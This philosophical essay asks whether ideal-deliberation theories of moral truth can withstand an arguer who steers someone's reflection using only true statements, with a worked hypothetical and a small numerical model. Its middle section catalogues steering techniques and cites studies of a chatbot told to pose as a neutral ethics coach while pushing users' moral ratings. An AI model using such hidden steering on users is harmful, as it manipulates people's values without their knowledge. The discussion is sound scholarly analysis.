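# Can ideal-deliberation accounts of moral truth survive an arguer who controls the deliberation?

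## What ideal-deliberation accounts say and what a controlling arguer is

On an ideal-deliberation account, a moral claim is true because some person or group would endorse it after reflection under ideal conditions, which usually means knowing the relevant facts, thinking clearly and having enough time. Such accounts belong to metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what moral claims are about and whether anything makes them true. They are meant to fall between realism, on which moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks of them, and simple subjectivism, on which an action is right for a person when that person approves of it. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, describes their attraction in terms of the problems with those two views. Subjectivism leaves little room for anyone to be wrong, and realists have to explain what moral facts are, how people could know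 them and why those facts should move anyone to act. If moral truth depends on the responses people would have under suitable conditions, then actual people can be mistaken, even all of them together, and there need be no moral facts apart from human responses.

Southwood, in *Constructivism About Reasons*, finds a version of the idea in Glaucon's speech in Plato's *Republic* and follows it through Hobbes and Kant to John Rawls, Christine Korsgaard and Sharon Street. In the eighteenth century, David Hume and Adam Smith appealed to the feelings of a suitably placed spectator.

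All these accounts rely on reflection to settle moral questions, and other people can influence reflection. Suppose an adviser could use arguments to make someone sincerely hold any moral conclusion the adviser preferred. What that person would endorse then seems to give no answer, every answer, or the adviser's answer. How serious this problem is depends on the details of the account.

### The common form

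Most of the accounts fit one schema:

> A claim is true for S if, and because, S would endorse it after process D under conditions C.

S may be one person, a group or an imaginary observer. If S stands for every possible ideal judge, we can omit the words "for S" and call the claim simply true.

The schema has four parts. The starting attitudes are whatever S brings to reflection, such as desires, moral judgments and commitments. The process is what S does with them, such as gathering facts, comparing cases and looking for principles. Any actual course of reflection follows a particular path, meaning that S meets certain arguments and experiences in a certain order, with certain pauses. The conditions restrict which paths count, for instance by requiring full information or a calm mind, or by excluding threats. The rule turns the output of the process into truth. It is easy to overlook because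 its simplest version is "whatever S endorses at the end is true for S". But a theorist also needs a rule for cases in which S could reach more than one endpoint, and the simplest version doesn't cover them.

### The main versions

In 1952, Roderick Firth held that a moral statement means that any ideal observer would react in a certain way to the thing being judged. He made this observer omniscient about all non-moral facts and accepted that "any plausible description of an ideal observer will be a partial description of God" (quoted in Ben-Moshe). Richard Brandt used a similar observer more as a standard of correct judgment than as an account of what moral words mean, and he later asked which desires would survive vivid exposure to the facts. Peter Railton identified a person's good with what a fully informed version of that person would want the actual person to want. *Dispositional theories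 of value* (Lewis 2009, a reprint of a 1989 paper) gives the simplest version, on which values are exactly those things that people like us would tend to value under ideal conditions. David Lewis adds that a theorist still has to specify, among other things, what attitude valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Michael Smith held that what is desirable for us to do is what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, and he expected fully rational people to agree.

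Other versions are based on choice or agreement. Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose in an "original position" where nobody knows their own place in society. Jürgen Habermas counted a norm as valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a discussion free of coercion. Korsgaard and Street both begin from the individual's standpoint, meaning a person's whole set of values and normative judgments. Korsgaard, a Kantian constructivist, argues that anyone who values anything must value humanity, so some moral requirements follow from every agent's standpoint. Street, a Humean constructivist, holds instead that a person's reasons depend on the particular values that person happens to have.

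These accounts differ in subject as well as method. Rawls's is about social justice, Railton's is about a person's good, and Street's is about reasons of every kind. They also start from different attitudes. *What is Constructivism?* (Sebo 2009) classifies Rawls as starting from considered moral judgments, Korsgaard from reflective endorsement, and Street from the attitude of taking something to be a reason. An arguer who can change one of these attitudes may not be able to change another.

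### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls also supplied the most widely used account of how moral reflection ends, called reflective equilibrium. A person reaches this state when her principles, background beliefs and judgments about cases fit together after she has adjusted them to one another. She begins with considered moral judgments, the ones she makes calmly and with time to think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls required that she have the ability, opportunity and desire to judge rightly, meaning that she is well enough informed, is not frightened or upset, and does not stand to gain or lose by the answer. She then looks for principles that would account for her judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she may give up either one.

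In a narrow equilibrium, the principles do little more than organize her initial judgments. In a wide equilibrium, she also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and theories about subjects such as personal identity and how societies work. Rawls endorsed the wide version, which can change her views a great deal. Michael DePaul, who defends a radical form of the method, allows for a moral conversion in which someone comes to share the outlook of a Marx or a Nietzsche. Rawls treated even firm convictions, such as the conviction that religious intolerance is unjust, as "provisional fixed points". He granted that one person may have no unique equilibrium, and that the "course of reflection itself" may affect where she settles.

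"Reflective equilibrium" refers both to a state and to the process of reaching it. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) distinguish the two in their formal model. The distinction matters for persuasion because an arguer influences the process. Someone who checks only whether the person's final principles and judgments fit together may find no problem, wherever the arguer chose to stop.

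### Endorsed because good, or good because endorsed

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The same question applies to ideal endorsement. On the constitutive reading, ideal endorsement makes a claim true. On the tracking reading, it is a reliable sign of a moral truth that does not depend on it. Both readings are compatible with the statement that a claim is true if and only if S would endorse it under ideal conditions. A realist could accept that statement on the ground that a fully informed judge would, among other things, notice what is good. The word "because" in the schema rules out the tracking reading.

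Street's own answer, quoted in Greif's *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (2025), is that "Things are valuable ultimately because we value them, not the other way around." The model behind many constitutive accounts is what Rawls called pure procedural justice. If people make a series of fair bets, the final distribution of money is fair, whatever it is, because there is no separate standard of who ought to have won. A reader commenting on Sebo's essay contrasted games, where the winner is whoever the rules identify, with jury trials, where the verdict should match the defendant's actual guilt or innocence but may not.

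Suppose a persuader can lead S to endorse a claim by one path and to reject it by another, and both paths meet the conditions. On the tracking reading, at least one of those paths misleads S, because the persuader can change what S believes but not whether the claim is true. The realist still has a problem about what S has grounds to believe, since S's conviction is weak evidence if the persuader could as easily have produced the opposite one. On the constitutive reading, there is no independent fact for S to miss. A verdict is correct if it results from a permitted process, so the persuader helps to make S's verdict correct.

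That last step needs some care, because the constitutive reading gives authority to what S would ideally endorse, not to what S happens to think at a given time. Persuading an actual person therefore doesn't by itself change the moral truth. The persuader affects it only if her contribution is part of a process the account permits, or if she changes the starting attitudes from which the account works. A theorist who wants to rule out her influence has to address both possibilities.

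Constitutive accounts also differ in how much a controlling arguer could change. Southwood distinguishes theories that explain one truth about reasons by a more general one from theories of what it is to be a reason at all. He reads Rawls as plausibly offering the first kind, in which the original position shows what justice requires given that a just society exhibits a certain kind of impartiality. On that reading, the demand for impartiality does not result from the choice made in the original position, so an arguer who influenced the choosers would not change it. Theorists like Street, who aim to explain every normative reason, have no such independent demand to rely on.

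### Two senses of "would endorse"

"S would endorse it" can be a prediction about what S would come to think after going through the process under the conditions. Railton's and Lewis's formulas are most naturally read this way, and so is reflective equilibrium when philosophers treat it as something a person goes through. Such a prediction depends on S's psychology, including how S responds to the order of topics or to a well-chosen example.

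The phrase can also mean, as it does for Street, that the claim follows from S's standpoint, whether or not S ever sees it. Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, rejects the usual definition of constructivism in terms of a procedure and defines it in terms of the practical standpoint instead. Walden (2018), in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, quotes the constructivist formula: for a thing to be valuable is for its value to be "entailed from within the point of view" of a creature that already values things. Greif stresses that this construction is not a psychological process. He retells Street's example of a simple organism that values only its own survival and comes upon a plant that it doesn't know is poisonous. The organism has a reason not to eat the plant, even if it never finds out.

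How much an arguer can affect a person's reasons depends on which of the two senses is meant. Greif imagines Joe, who judges that he absolutely must be home before midnight and can get there in time only by catching the last train. Suppose a charming friend could talk him into staying for another drink and thinking nothing of it. If Joe's reasons depend on a prediction of what he would come to think, whether he has a reason to catch the train depends on whether the permitted conditions include the friend. If they depend on what follows from Joe's standpoint, he has a reason to catch the train however persuasive the friend is, and he makes a mistake by his own standards if he agrees to stay.

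The entailment sense therefore gives real protection, but less than it first appears to. The friend might go further and bring Joe to care less about getting home, and then what follows from Joe's standpoint would change too. Street also recognises the difficulty that when a person's judgments conflict, what follows from them can depend on which judgment one takes up first.

### The controlling arguer

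A controlling arguer is someone who can get a person to sincerely endorse, on reflection, any of a wide range of conclusions by choosing what the person hears and when.

A controlling arguer differs from a good teacher in the range of conclusions she could lead a person to accept. A teacher who convinces a student that slavery is wrong, but could not have convinced the same student that it is right, has shown no control in this sense. A controlling arguer could have led the student to either conclusion. She can still count as controlling if she is unable to make anyone approve of torture for fun but can settle what a person thinks about taxation, euthanasia and the treatment of animals.

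The arguer controls which points a person hears, in what order and when. She can do so using only true statements and valid arguments. She may mean no harm and be acting on a sincere moral conviction. A school or church could exert the same control with no single person in charge. Chance could also take someone along the same path, through books picked up in a certain order, but the arguer has a purpose, so where the person ends up reflects what somebody else wanted.

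The person who comes out of a controlled deliberation sincerely holds her new view, and nobody has threatened or drugged her. She can give her reasons, answer the objections she has met, and explain why her earlier view now seems confused to her. If asked, she says she reflected properly. These features make the case hard for ideal-deliberation accounts, most of which could easily handle a case of hypnosis.

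An arguer's control is a matter of degree. It depends on how wide a range of conclusions she can produce, how often she succeeds, how much of a person's reading and company she has to manage, and how long the conclusions last after she has gone. Every effective moral persuader has some control, and the definition describes the extreme case. Nobody needs to believe that a perfect controlling arguer exists. How close actual persuaders come is an empirical question, and a theorist who idealises S heavily may be able to argue that no arguer would have any power over such a listener.

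Tomas, a hypothetical member of a hospital ethics committee, has no settled moral theory. He thinks it matters a great deal how many people a decision helps, and that there are things one may not do to a person. An adviser has a month of evenings to talk with him.

She might begin with a lifeboat that can reach either five swimmers or one. She moves to a scarce drug that will cure one patient or, divided, five others, and then to a runaway trolley that Tomas can turn away from five people and towards one. Each time he chooses to save the five, and she offers him a principle that seems to explain why: do whatever leaves people best off overall. She waits until then to bring up a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a sixth for his organs. Tomas recoils. She points out, correctly, that such killings would wreck people's trust in hospitals, so his principle will nearly always forbid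 them. She also suggests that his reaction comes more from the history of human emotions than from anything about the case. He thinks it over for a week and keeps the principle, and is now a thoughtful utilitarian.

Or she might begin with the surgeon, then move to a sheriff who frames an innocent man to prevent a riot, and then to the philosophers' "utility monster", a creature that enjoys resources so intensely that total happiness would be greatest if everyone gave it everything. The principle that now seems to explain Tomas's answers is that each person has claims which no sum of benefits to others can override. When the lifeboat comes up, he still sends it to the five and sees no conflict, because he violates nobody's claims by doing so. The trolley troubles him, but he treats it as a hard case and ends up a convinced defender of rights.

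Suppose that, whichever case the adviser raises first, Tomas has considered the same cases and facts by the end of the month, has stayed calm throughout and has nothing to gain from the answer. His judgments and principles fit together either way, but one month leads him to see killing as callous and the other leads him to see the refusal to kill as squeamish. Is it true, for Tomas, that the surgeon may not kill even if nobody would ever find out? A realist will say that the question has an answer and that one of the two months led him away from it. Someone who holds that the truth for Tomas is whatever he would come to endorse has to say that it depends on which case the adviser raised first, or else find a condition that disqualifies her. Someone who looks to what his standpoint already implied needs it to have implied an answer. If his concern for numbers and his concern for persons conflicted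 and neither was stronger, there may have been no answer until the adviser gave him a standpoint that implied one.

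## How an arguer can steer reflection using only true statements

Tomas's adviser told him nothing false. She chose which case he would consider first, and his own efforts to make sense of the cases led him from there to his conclusion. An arguer who sticks to true statements and valid arguments can steer reflection through several other choices of this kind, and a condition that blocks one of them can leave the others open. If a theorist requires that S hear every relevant fact, for instance, the arguer can no longer omit any, but she still chooses the order and wording.

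### The means of steering

An arguer can steer reflection most obviously by choosing which considerations come up. A woman deciding whether to give up meat could spend a month reading accurate reports from inside chicken sheds, or a month reading accurate ones about herders who have no other way to feed their children. In the model of *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), a sender does about as well as she can by claiming that things are somewhat better than they are and disclosing data that look as they would if the claim were true. This works because the receiver can't check what the sender left out or how much data she had. A moral adviser can leave the inflated claim unstated and let the listener infer it.

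A listener who suspects that a speaker has an agenda has some defence. According to *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021), he discounts what she offers, and if she seems highly motivated, he treats weak evidence from her as a sign that she has nothing stronger. If a keen vegetarian offers only one mediocre argument, for example, her listener may reasonably conclude that she has no better one. This defence works only if the listener knows which conclusion the speaker favours.

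An arguer who leaves nothing out can still steer reflection by choosing the order. A man thinking about punishment might first hear about a murderer who feels no remorse, and a week later about the murderer's childhood, which now sounds like an excuse. If he hears about the childhood first, the murder may sound like its result. Experimenters have looked for such order effects in real moral judgments. One reason to expect them is that early verdicts constrain later ones. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated agents who consider one case at a time and test it against a rule. Once an agent has accepted or rejected a case, the verdict is fixed, and any later change to the rule has to be consistent with it.

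An arguer can also steer reflection by choosing among true descriptions of a case. A doctor who turns off a ventilator "lets the patient die" or "stops the machine that is keeping her alive", and both descriptions may be true. Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026), in *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion*, take an extreme example from the historian Baruch Halpern. In the annals of the Assyrian king Tiglath-Pileser, burning a grain field becomes the conquest of the territory beyond it. Halpern's remedy is to ask what is the least the king could have done that would let him make the claim. Someone who hears that a pension reform "abandons the old" can ask the same question. But the remedy relies on knowing how the speaker distorts things, and Conradie and colleagues point out that a speaker can mislead people about that too, as a stage magician does when he lets the audience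 think they have spotted the trick.

A reasoner who isn't swayed by the order of the options may still be swayed by how they are described. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports the effects of training a language model on moral argument. Reversing the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas changed the model's verdict in 14.3% of pairs before the training and 6.6% after it. On a separate test, however, the trained model went along with the user's framing slightly more often than before (7.5% against 5.2%). Language models may not revise their judgments as people do, but the result shows that one weakness can shrink without the other shrinking.

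An arguer can also steer reflection by presenting some facts more vividly than others, and this is hard to prevent. An adviser who wants a donor to support a local hospital can show him a photograph of one sick child and a table listing four thousand malaria deaths abroad. Brandt's test for desires requires vivid exposure to the facts, so a theorist who uses a test like his can't ban vividness. He could require equal vividness on both sides, but it is unclear what would make four thousand deaths as vivid as the photograph.

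The arguer may be able to steer reflection without making any statements, by choosing what someone experiences. Suppose a legislator is unsure about assisted dying. The arguer could arrange for him to spend a week in a well-run hospice where patients die peacefully, or a week beside a patient whose pain no drug controls and who begs for help to die. Both weeks would teach him something real. But either may change what he notices and cares about without giving him premises he could later dispute, as an argument would.

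An arguer can also steer reflection with questions, which can't be false because they assert nothing. If a nurse gave the last bed to a friend, a person will probably judge her more harshly after being asked "Who else needed that bed?" than after being asked "What would you have said to your friend?" *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a chatbot that was instructed to steer people in this way. It was to present itself as a neutral ethics coach and discuss an event that the user had rated for immorality from 1 to 9. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot was to push it up "through questions and comparisons", raising matters such as foreseeable harm and neglected alternatives. If the rating was above 5, it was to push it down. The direction therefore depended on the user's initial rating, not on the merits of the case.

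Pauses matter because people settle their views during them. A parole board member hears the victim's mother in the afternoon and sleeps on it. By the time the prisoner's lawyer speaks the next morning, the board member has formed a view, and the lawyer has to change it. If both had spoken before the break, the board member would have weighed what they said together.

Finally, the arguer can choose when to call the reflection finished. Suppose a man wavers for weeks between loyalty and fairness over whether to report his brother's tax fraud. On a day when he leans towards fairness, the arguer tells him that he seems to have reached his answer. A study of conversations with a chatbot suggests that the timing could matter. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people after each of the chatbot's messages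 how far they agreed with a proposition such as "Social media are making people stupid." Of the 84 people whose answers they sorted into groups, 44 barely moved, while the other 40 moved a good deal early on and then drifted part of the way back. Most of these propositions were not strictly moral ones, but if moral opinions behave similarly, an arguer who asks for the verdict early gets a bigger change than one who waits.

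Few persuaders seem to restrict themselves to true statements unless they have to. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human and AI persuaders tried to lead people to wrong answers, and a persuader used misleading but technically true statements without also using false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations (1.4%). The real figure may be higher, because misleading statements are harder to spot than false ones. Even so, hardly anyone in the experiment tried this approach, so it doesn't show how well a skilled persuader would do if restricted to true statements.

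### A small model

We can represent most of these choices in a simple model. A state is a list of numbers that give the strength of each of S's relevant judgments. An argument is a function that takes S from one state to another. After each argument, S restores coherence by applying another function, which adjusts the strengths to fit one another. S's resting point is its state after the last argument and the adjustment that follows. The reachable set contains every resting point that S can reach by a permitted path.

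Let A stand for hearing argument *a* and then restoring coherence, and let B stand for doing the same with argument *b*. Starting from state *x*, the order of the arguments matters when B(A(*x*)) differs from A(B(*x*)), that is, when A and B do not commute.

Suppose Tomas is drawn to both of the principles he might have ended up with, the utilitarian principle P and the principle Q about individual claims. The lifeboat argument, *a*, adds 2 to the strength of P, and the surgeon argument, *b*, adds 2 to the strength of Q. Tomas restores coherence by siding with the stronger principle, which gains 1 while the weaker one loses 1. If they are equally strong, nothing changes.

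| Start and order | After first argument | After restoring coherence | After second argument | At rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P 5, Q 5; *a* then *b* | P 7, Q 5 | P 8, Q 4 | P 8, Q 6 | P 9, Q 5 |
| P 5, Q 5; *b* then *a* | P 5, Q 7 | P 4, Q 8 | P 6, Q 8 | P 5, Q 9 |
| P 8, Q 5; *a* then *b* | P 10, Q 5 | P 11, Q 4 | P 11, Q 6 | P 12, Q 5 |
| P 8, Q 5; *b* then *a* | P 8, Q 7 | P 9, Q 6 | P 11, Q 6 | P 12, Q 5 |

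When the two principles start with equal scores, Tomas ends up committed to whichever one the adviser supports first, although he hears the same two arguments either way. Each argument adds 2 to the principle it supports, so if he never restored coherence, P and Q would both end at 7 in either order. The adviser can steer him because he tries to make his judgments fit together, as he must to reach reflective equilibrium.

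When P starts at 8, the order doesn't change even the final numbers. Argument *b* brings Q to within 1 of P, but P is still ahead when Tomas restores coherence. With these numbers, the order decides the winner only if one principle starts less than 2 ahead of the other, because only then can a single argument change which one leads. The adviser is equally skilled in every row of the table, so whether she can steer Tomas between P and Q by choosing the order depends on where he starts.

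Whether the ordering trick works also depends on how Tomas revises. Suppose he restores coherence by compromise, so that the stronger principle loses 1 and the weaker gains 1. Starting from 5 and 5, argument *a* takes him to P 7, Q 5, and the compromise brings both to 6. Argument *b* then takes Q to 8, and the compromise brings both to 7. The other order also ends with both at 7. The trick fails if he revises this way, but he never comes to favor either principle.

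Pausing to restore coherence protects some deliberators from the adviser and exposes others. Suppose the adviser has a second argument for Q, as strong as the surgeon argument, and uses both on the Tomas who starts at P 8, Q 5. If he restores coherence after each argument, he goes from 8 and 5 to 9 and 6, then to 10 and 7, and P keeps its lead of 3 however many such arguments she produces. If she gives him both before he restores coherence, Q reaches 9 while P is still at 8, and he settles at P 7, Q 10. For the Tomas who starts level, however, hearing *a* and *b* without a pause removes her power and leaves him at 7 and 7. So a theorist can't protect everybody by requiring frequent pauses, or by forbidding them.

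More elaborate models behave similarly. In the formal model of reflective equilibrium that Beisbart and colleagues built, an agent adjusts a theory and a set of commitments to each other until nothing changes. In one of their examples, two rival principles each account for an equal share of the starting commitments, so there are two best endpoints, and a random choice decides which one the agent reaches. Replacing one starting commitment with its negation leaves only one best endpoint. The tied agent is like Tomas at 5 and 5, and an arguer could settle the outcome in place of the random choice.

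How people revise their beliefs also matters in groups. The philosopher Daniel Singer and his team simulated people exchanging reasons, as Penn Today's *Polarization can happen even when rational people listen each other* describes. The simulated people did not polarize when they had perfect memories and shared all their reasons. With limited memories, they still did not polarize if they forgot reasons at random or forgot the least weighty first, but they did if they tended to keep the reasons that fitted their existing views.

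Listeners also differ in what they think an objection proves. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) models a sender who wants a receiver to believe, falsely, that one thing has no effect on another. She can't persuade a sophisticated receiver, because she can never prove the claim conclusively. She may persuade a naive one by "nitpicking", which means exposing a real defect elsewhere in his account of the causes and offering a complete replacement that fits. Similarly, if Tomas defended his view of the surgeon with several good arguments and one bad one, an adviser could accurately refute the bad one and offer him a tidy theory to replace them all.

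### Order-dependence and total control

S's reflection is order-dependent if two permitted orders of the same material can bring S to different conclusions. *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (2008) describes a similar idea, the political scientist Paul Pierson's account of path dependence in history, in which early events select among several possible equilibria. Total control, the ability to bring S to any conclusion, requires much more. Every conclusion must have a path that ends there, and the arguer must be able to find that path and keep S on it. The first two rows of the table do not show that the adviser has this control over Tomas.

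When Tomas starts level, the order of the arguments affects where he ends up, but he can reach only a few states. If he must hear both arguments, he has two possible resting points. If the adviser may also stop early or say nothing, there are three more (P 8, Q 4; P 4, Q 8; and the starting state), and none of them makes him an egoist or a believer in the divine right of kings. The arguer of the first section, who could settle what someone thinks about euthanasia but not about torture for fun, falls between the two extremes. A theorist therefore has to ask which conclusions an arguer can reach from a given start, and knowing that order sometimes matters doesn't answer that.

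Order-dependence can also arise without an arguer, even where an arguer could do little to steer the outcome. When Baumgaertner and Lassiter started ten agents with different rules, the agents usually reached close to ten different equilibria. Even agents with the same starting rule, the same intuitions and the same order of cases could diverge, because small random differences affected whether they resolved a conflict by changing the rule, stretching it, ignoring the intuition or putting the case off. Varying the order of cases made them diverge more. Random variation in these choices gives a person more possible endpoints, but it also makes it harder for an arguer to bring him to the one she wants.

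An arguer is also limited when her listener knows her method. Sorokin (2026), in *Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion*, analyses a sender who commits to a rule for what she will disclose and a receiver who knows the rule and updates correctly on it. The receiver's final beliefs must then average out to the receiver's initial beliefs. Suppose the adviser wants Tomas to be 90% sure that a secret organ killing would stay secret, and he currently gives it a 30% chance. If he knows her rule, she can bring him to 90% at most one time in three, and only if he drops to zero the other two times, because his final beliefs must average 30%. Truthful disclosure also cannot make him reconsider a possibility that his existing knowledge rules out.

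The same averaging requirement explains why predictable steering looks suspicious. *Polarization is not standard Bayesian* applies the requirement to politics, where we can often use where people live and whom they know to predict how their opinions will develop. If someone who updated in the standard way could foresee that he would be a utilitarian by the end of the month, he would already have moved in that direction. So an adviser who can reliably choose which view Tomas ends up with must be relying either on something he doesn't know about her method or on his not updating in the standard way.

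It is less clear how far this protects his moral judgments. When he estimates the probability that a killing would stay secret, he is estimating a fact that does not depend on what he concludes. On the tracking reading, the wrongness of the killing does not depend on his conclusion either, so he could treat her arguments as evidence about it and correct for her method. On the constitutive reading, what is true for him may depend on where the conversation ends, and it is hard to say what his starting probability would be about.

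### What the model leaves out

The adviser's task is easier in the model than it would be in life in some respects. Tomas never suspects her, forgets, or asks his sister what she thinks. He also doesn't drift back after the last argument, as many people in the study by Moore and colleagues did during the conversation itself. And the adviser knows his starting strengths exactly. If she couldn't tell whether P began at 5 or at 8, she wouldn't know whether opening with the surgeon would win him over to Q.

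His way of restoring coherence is artificial too. Each time he does it, the leading principle gains 1, and he does it once per argument only because the model stipulates it. If he kept going with no new arguments, the gap would grow forever. A better model would have him stop when a further adjustment changes nothing, as the agents in Beisbart and colleagues' model do. But that model gives commitments no strengths, so it can't represent a principle that starts slightly ahead.

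Other omissions make the adviser look weaker than she might be. The model has only two principles, but a real adviser can introduce a third that Tomas has never considered. It also gives each argument a fixed force, although the lifeboat case may count for less once he has considered the surgeon case. Finally, it keeps his way of revising his views constant, but the adviser in the original example gave him a reason to distrust his recoil from the surgeon case. If he accepts that reason, he will probably give less weight to his next strong reaction too, whatever the case, and the model's numbers for P and Q cannot represent that change.

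## The objection: many endpoints and no fact about which is right

If permitted paths can lead Tomas to opposite conclusions about the surgeon, an ideal-deliberation account has to say which conclusion, if either, is true for him. The objection is that the account has no good way to do this.

### The argument

1. A claim is true for S if and only if, and because, S would endorse it after ideal reflection.
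2. Ideal reflection can follow many permitted paths.
3. For a wide range of claims, some permitted paths end with S endorsing the claim and others end with S endorsing its negation.
4. For any such claim, the account gives no verdict until the theorist says which paths count.
5. The theorist can require S to endorse the claim at the end of some path, every path, one privileged path or most paths.
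6. If some path is enough, contradictory claims are true. If S must endorse the claim on every path, few contested claims are true. A theorist who privileges one path, or who goes by most paths, has to justify the privilege or the method of counting, and the account offers no way to do that.
7. So, for a wide range of claims, the account either fails to say what is true or relies on a standard that it can't supply.

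The argument doesn't mention a controlling arguer, but she matters because step 3 would be true if such an arguer were possible. Chance could also make it true. For step 3, it is enough that S could end up on either side of any given claim, so the arguer doesn't need total control.

A realist will reject step 1, and someone who expects reflection to converge will reject step 3. Street can reject step 2, because she looks to what follows from a person's standpoint, not to a process. Even if all three steps are accepted, a person might never reach a final view. A forum comment, *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, raises the possibility that someone's conclusions would "keep wandering chaotically" as he revisited old arguments.

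### Which paths count

Suppose a claim is true for Tomas if at least one path of deliberation would end with him endorsing it. Then it is true for him that the surgeon may not kill, because one month with the adviser would lead him to endorse that, and also true that the surgeon may, because the other month would lead him to endorse that instead. The theorist can reply that no path ends with Tomas endorsing both claims, so their conjunction isn't true for him. But then he could believe two moral truths and be wrong only in combining them, and the surgeon would be no closer to knowing whether to operate.

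One path is more plausibly enough to justify a belief than to make it true. In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) uses computer simulations to argue that reflective equilibrium is a pluralist account of justification, on which people can be justified in holding different views. Two detectives with different evidence can both be justified in naming different culprits, but they can't both be right. A theorist who says that ideal endorsement makes a claim true therefore needs more than this kind of justification.

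If a claim is true for Tomas only when he would endorse it at the end of every path, the contradiction disappears, but most of what he wanted to know goes unanswered. It is neither true for him that the surgeon may kill nor true for him that the surgeon may not kill. It may still be true that the surgeon either may or may not kill, since Tomas accepts that at both endpoints. Some philosophers treat vague words the same way. They say that if a man is a borderline case of baldness, it is neither true that he is bald nor true that he isn't, although he is certainly one or the other.

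On this reading, torture for fun is still wrong if no permitted path would lead Tomas to approve of it. But if even one permitted path led him to approve, it would no longer be true that torture for fun is wrong, however unlikely he was to follow that path. Theorists might repair the reading by discounting strange paths, but they would then need a reason to call a path strange.

A theorist who privileges one path avoids both contradictions and gaps. A realist could privilege the path most likely to lead to the moral truth. On the constitutive reading, there is no moral truth until the theorist has chosen a path, so the theorist has to justify the choice in some other way.

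*Whose expected value?*, a forum post about forming beliefs by asking what an ideal reasoner would think, follows the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in doubting that any reflection process is uniquely privileged. Carlsmith had long taken an ideal-deliberation account as something like his best guess about ethics. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too must ask whether her ideal reflection includes reading it. She may now regard the book as a kind of brainwashing, but would regard it as a revelation if she read it. To say which view is correct, we would already need to know which path of reflection is privileged.

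Carlsmith considers whether a deliberator's own attitudes could settle which endpoint is right. She may be torn between several ways of reflecting, and telling her to choose by the best method would be like telling a committee that disagrees about voting rules to vote on them using the best rule. Even if she prefers one method, it is unclear why that preference should be immune from criticism when all her other attitudes are open to it. If the method told her to give up something she cherished, she might reasonably conclude that the method was flawed.

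Alternatively, the right process could be the one she would approve of after going through it. Carlsmith objects that this test is too easy to pass. Someone who brainwashed him into caring only about paperclips could probably also make him believe that the brainwashing had shown him the truth. Tomas would pass the test after either month. Requiring him to approve each small step before taking it wouldn't help, because he approved every step in both months.

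The remaining option is to accept the view that most paths lead to, which requires a way to count paths. Suppose again that Tomas starts evenly balanced between his two principles, so that whichever argument he hears first decides where he ends up. If he will hear about the lifeboat, the surgeon and the sheriff, there are six possible orders, and four begin with the surgeon or the sheriff, so most paths make him a defender of rights. But the surgeon and the sheriff make much the same point. If we count them as one argument, there are only two orders, and neither view has a majority. If we count them separately and add the scarce drug and the trolley, three of the five cases support the utilitarian principle, and one of those three comes first in most orders. An arguer could produce a majority for either view by inventing variations on a case that supports it.

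Majorities can also be inconsistent. Suppose Tomas's committee is deciding whether to fund a cancer drug and whether to keep a maternity ward open. On a third of his paths, he concludes that the hospital must do both. On another third, he concludes that it must fund the drug and must not do both, and on the rest, that it must keep the ward open and must not do both. So he reaches each of three conclusions on two-thirds of his paths: that the hospital must fund the drug, that it must keep the ward open, and that it must not do both. If a majority is enough for truth, all three claims are true, and the hospital can't comply with all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on counterfactuals (claims about what would have happened if things had been different) describes a similar problem for theories on which an outcome "would" happen if its chance is high enough. Two outcomes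 can each be likely enough even though their combination isn't. A higher threshold would avoid the inconsistency in the hospital case, but with enough claims the problem returns at any threshold below 100% of paths.

### "Would" and "might"

Appealing to the ordinary meaning of "would" in "what S *would* endorse" doesn't avoid the choice among these four options, at least on the standard analysis of the word. On that analysis, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C holds in all the closest possible worlds where A holds. For Lewis, the closest worlds are those most similar to the actual world. Many philosophers, though not all, hold that C *might* have happened if it holds in at least one of the closest worlds. If the worlds where Tomas hears about the lifeboat first are as close as those where he hears about the surgeon first, then he might come to endorse either view,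 but it isn't true of either that he would. The ordinary meaning of "would" therefore seems to commit the theorist to requiring every path, or at least every path in the closest worlds.

Some theorists rule out ties, so that one world is always the closest. There is then exactly one view that Tomas would endorse, but that world could be the closest because of something as trivial as which book is on top of the pile on his desk.

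Closeness also varies with context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. If Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? The answer depends on whether we hold fixed his brutality or the weapons he knew. Similarly, what Tomas would think after ideal reflection may depend on whether we hold fixed his temperament, his friends or the contents of his local library, and the phrase "ideal reflection" doesn't specify which. If ideal reflection is impossible, for instance because nobody could know all the facts, Lewis's version has another awkward result. It makes a "would" claim automatically true when there is no world to consider where its "if" clause holds, so Tomas would endorse every moral claim and also its negation.

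A defender can reply that the objection proves too much. Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, argues that most of our ordinary "would" claims are false because there is nearly always some chance that things would have gone differently. By that standard, it is false that a plate would fall if you dropped it. Most people will conclude that the standard is too strict. If we can ignore the tiny chance that the plate wouldn't fall, we can also ignore the tiny chance that some bizarre sequence of books would make Tomas approve of torture. This is a good reply to an arguer who relies on bizarre sequences, but it doesn't help with the surgeon case, where Tomas could reach either endpoint equally easily.

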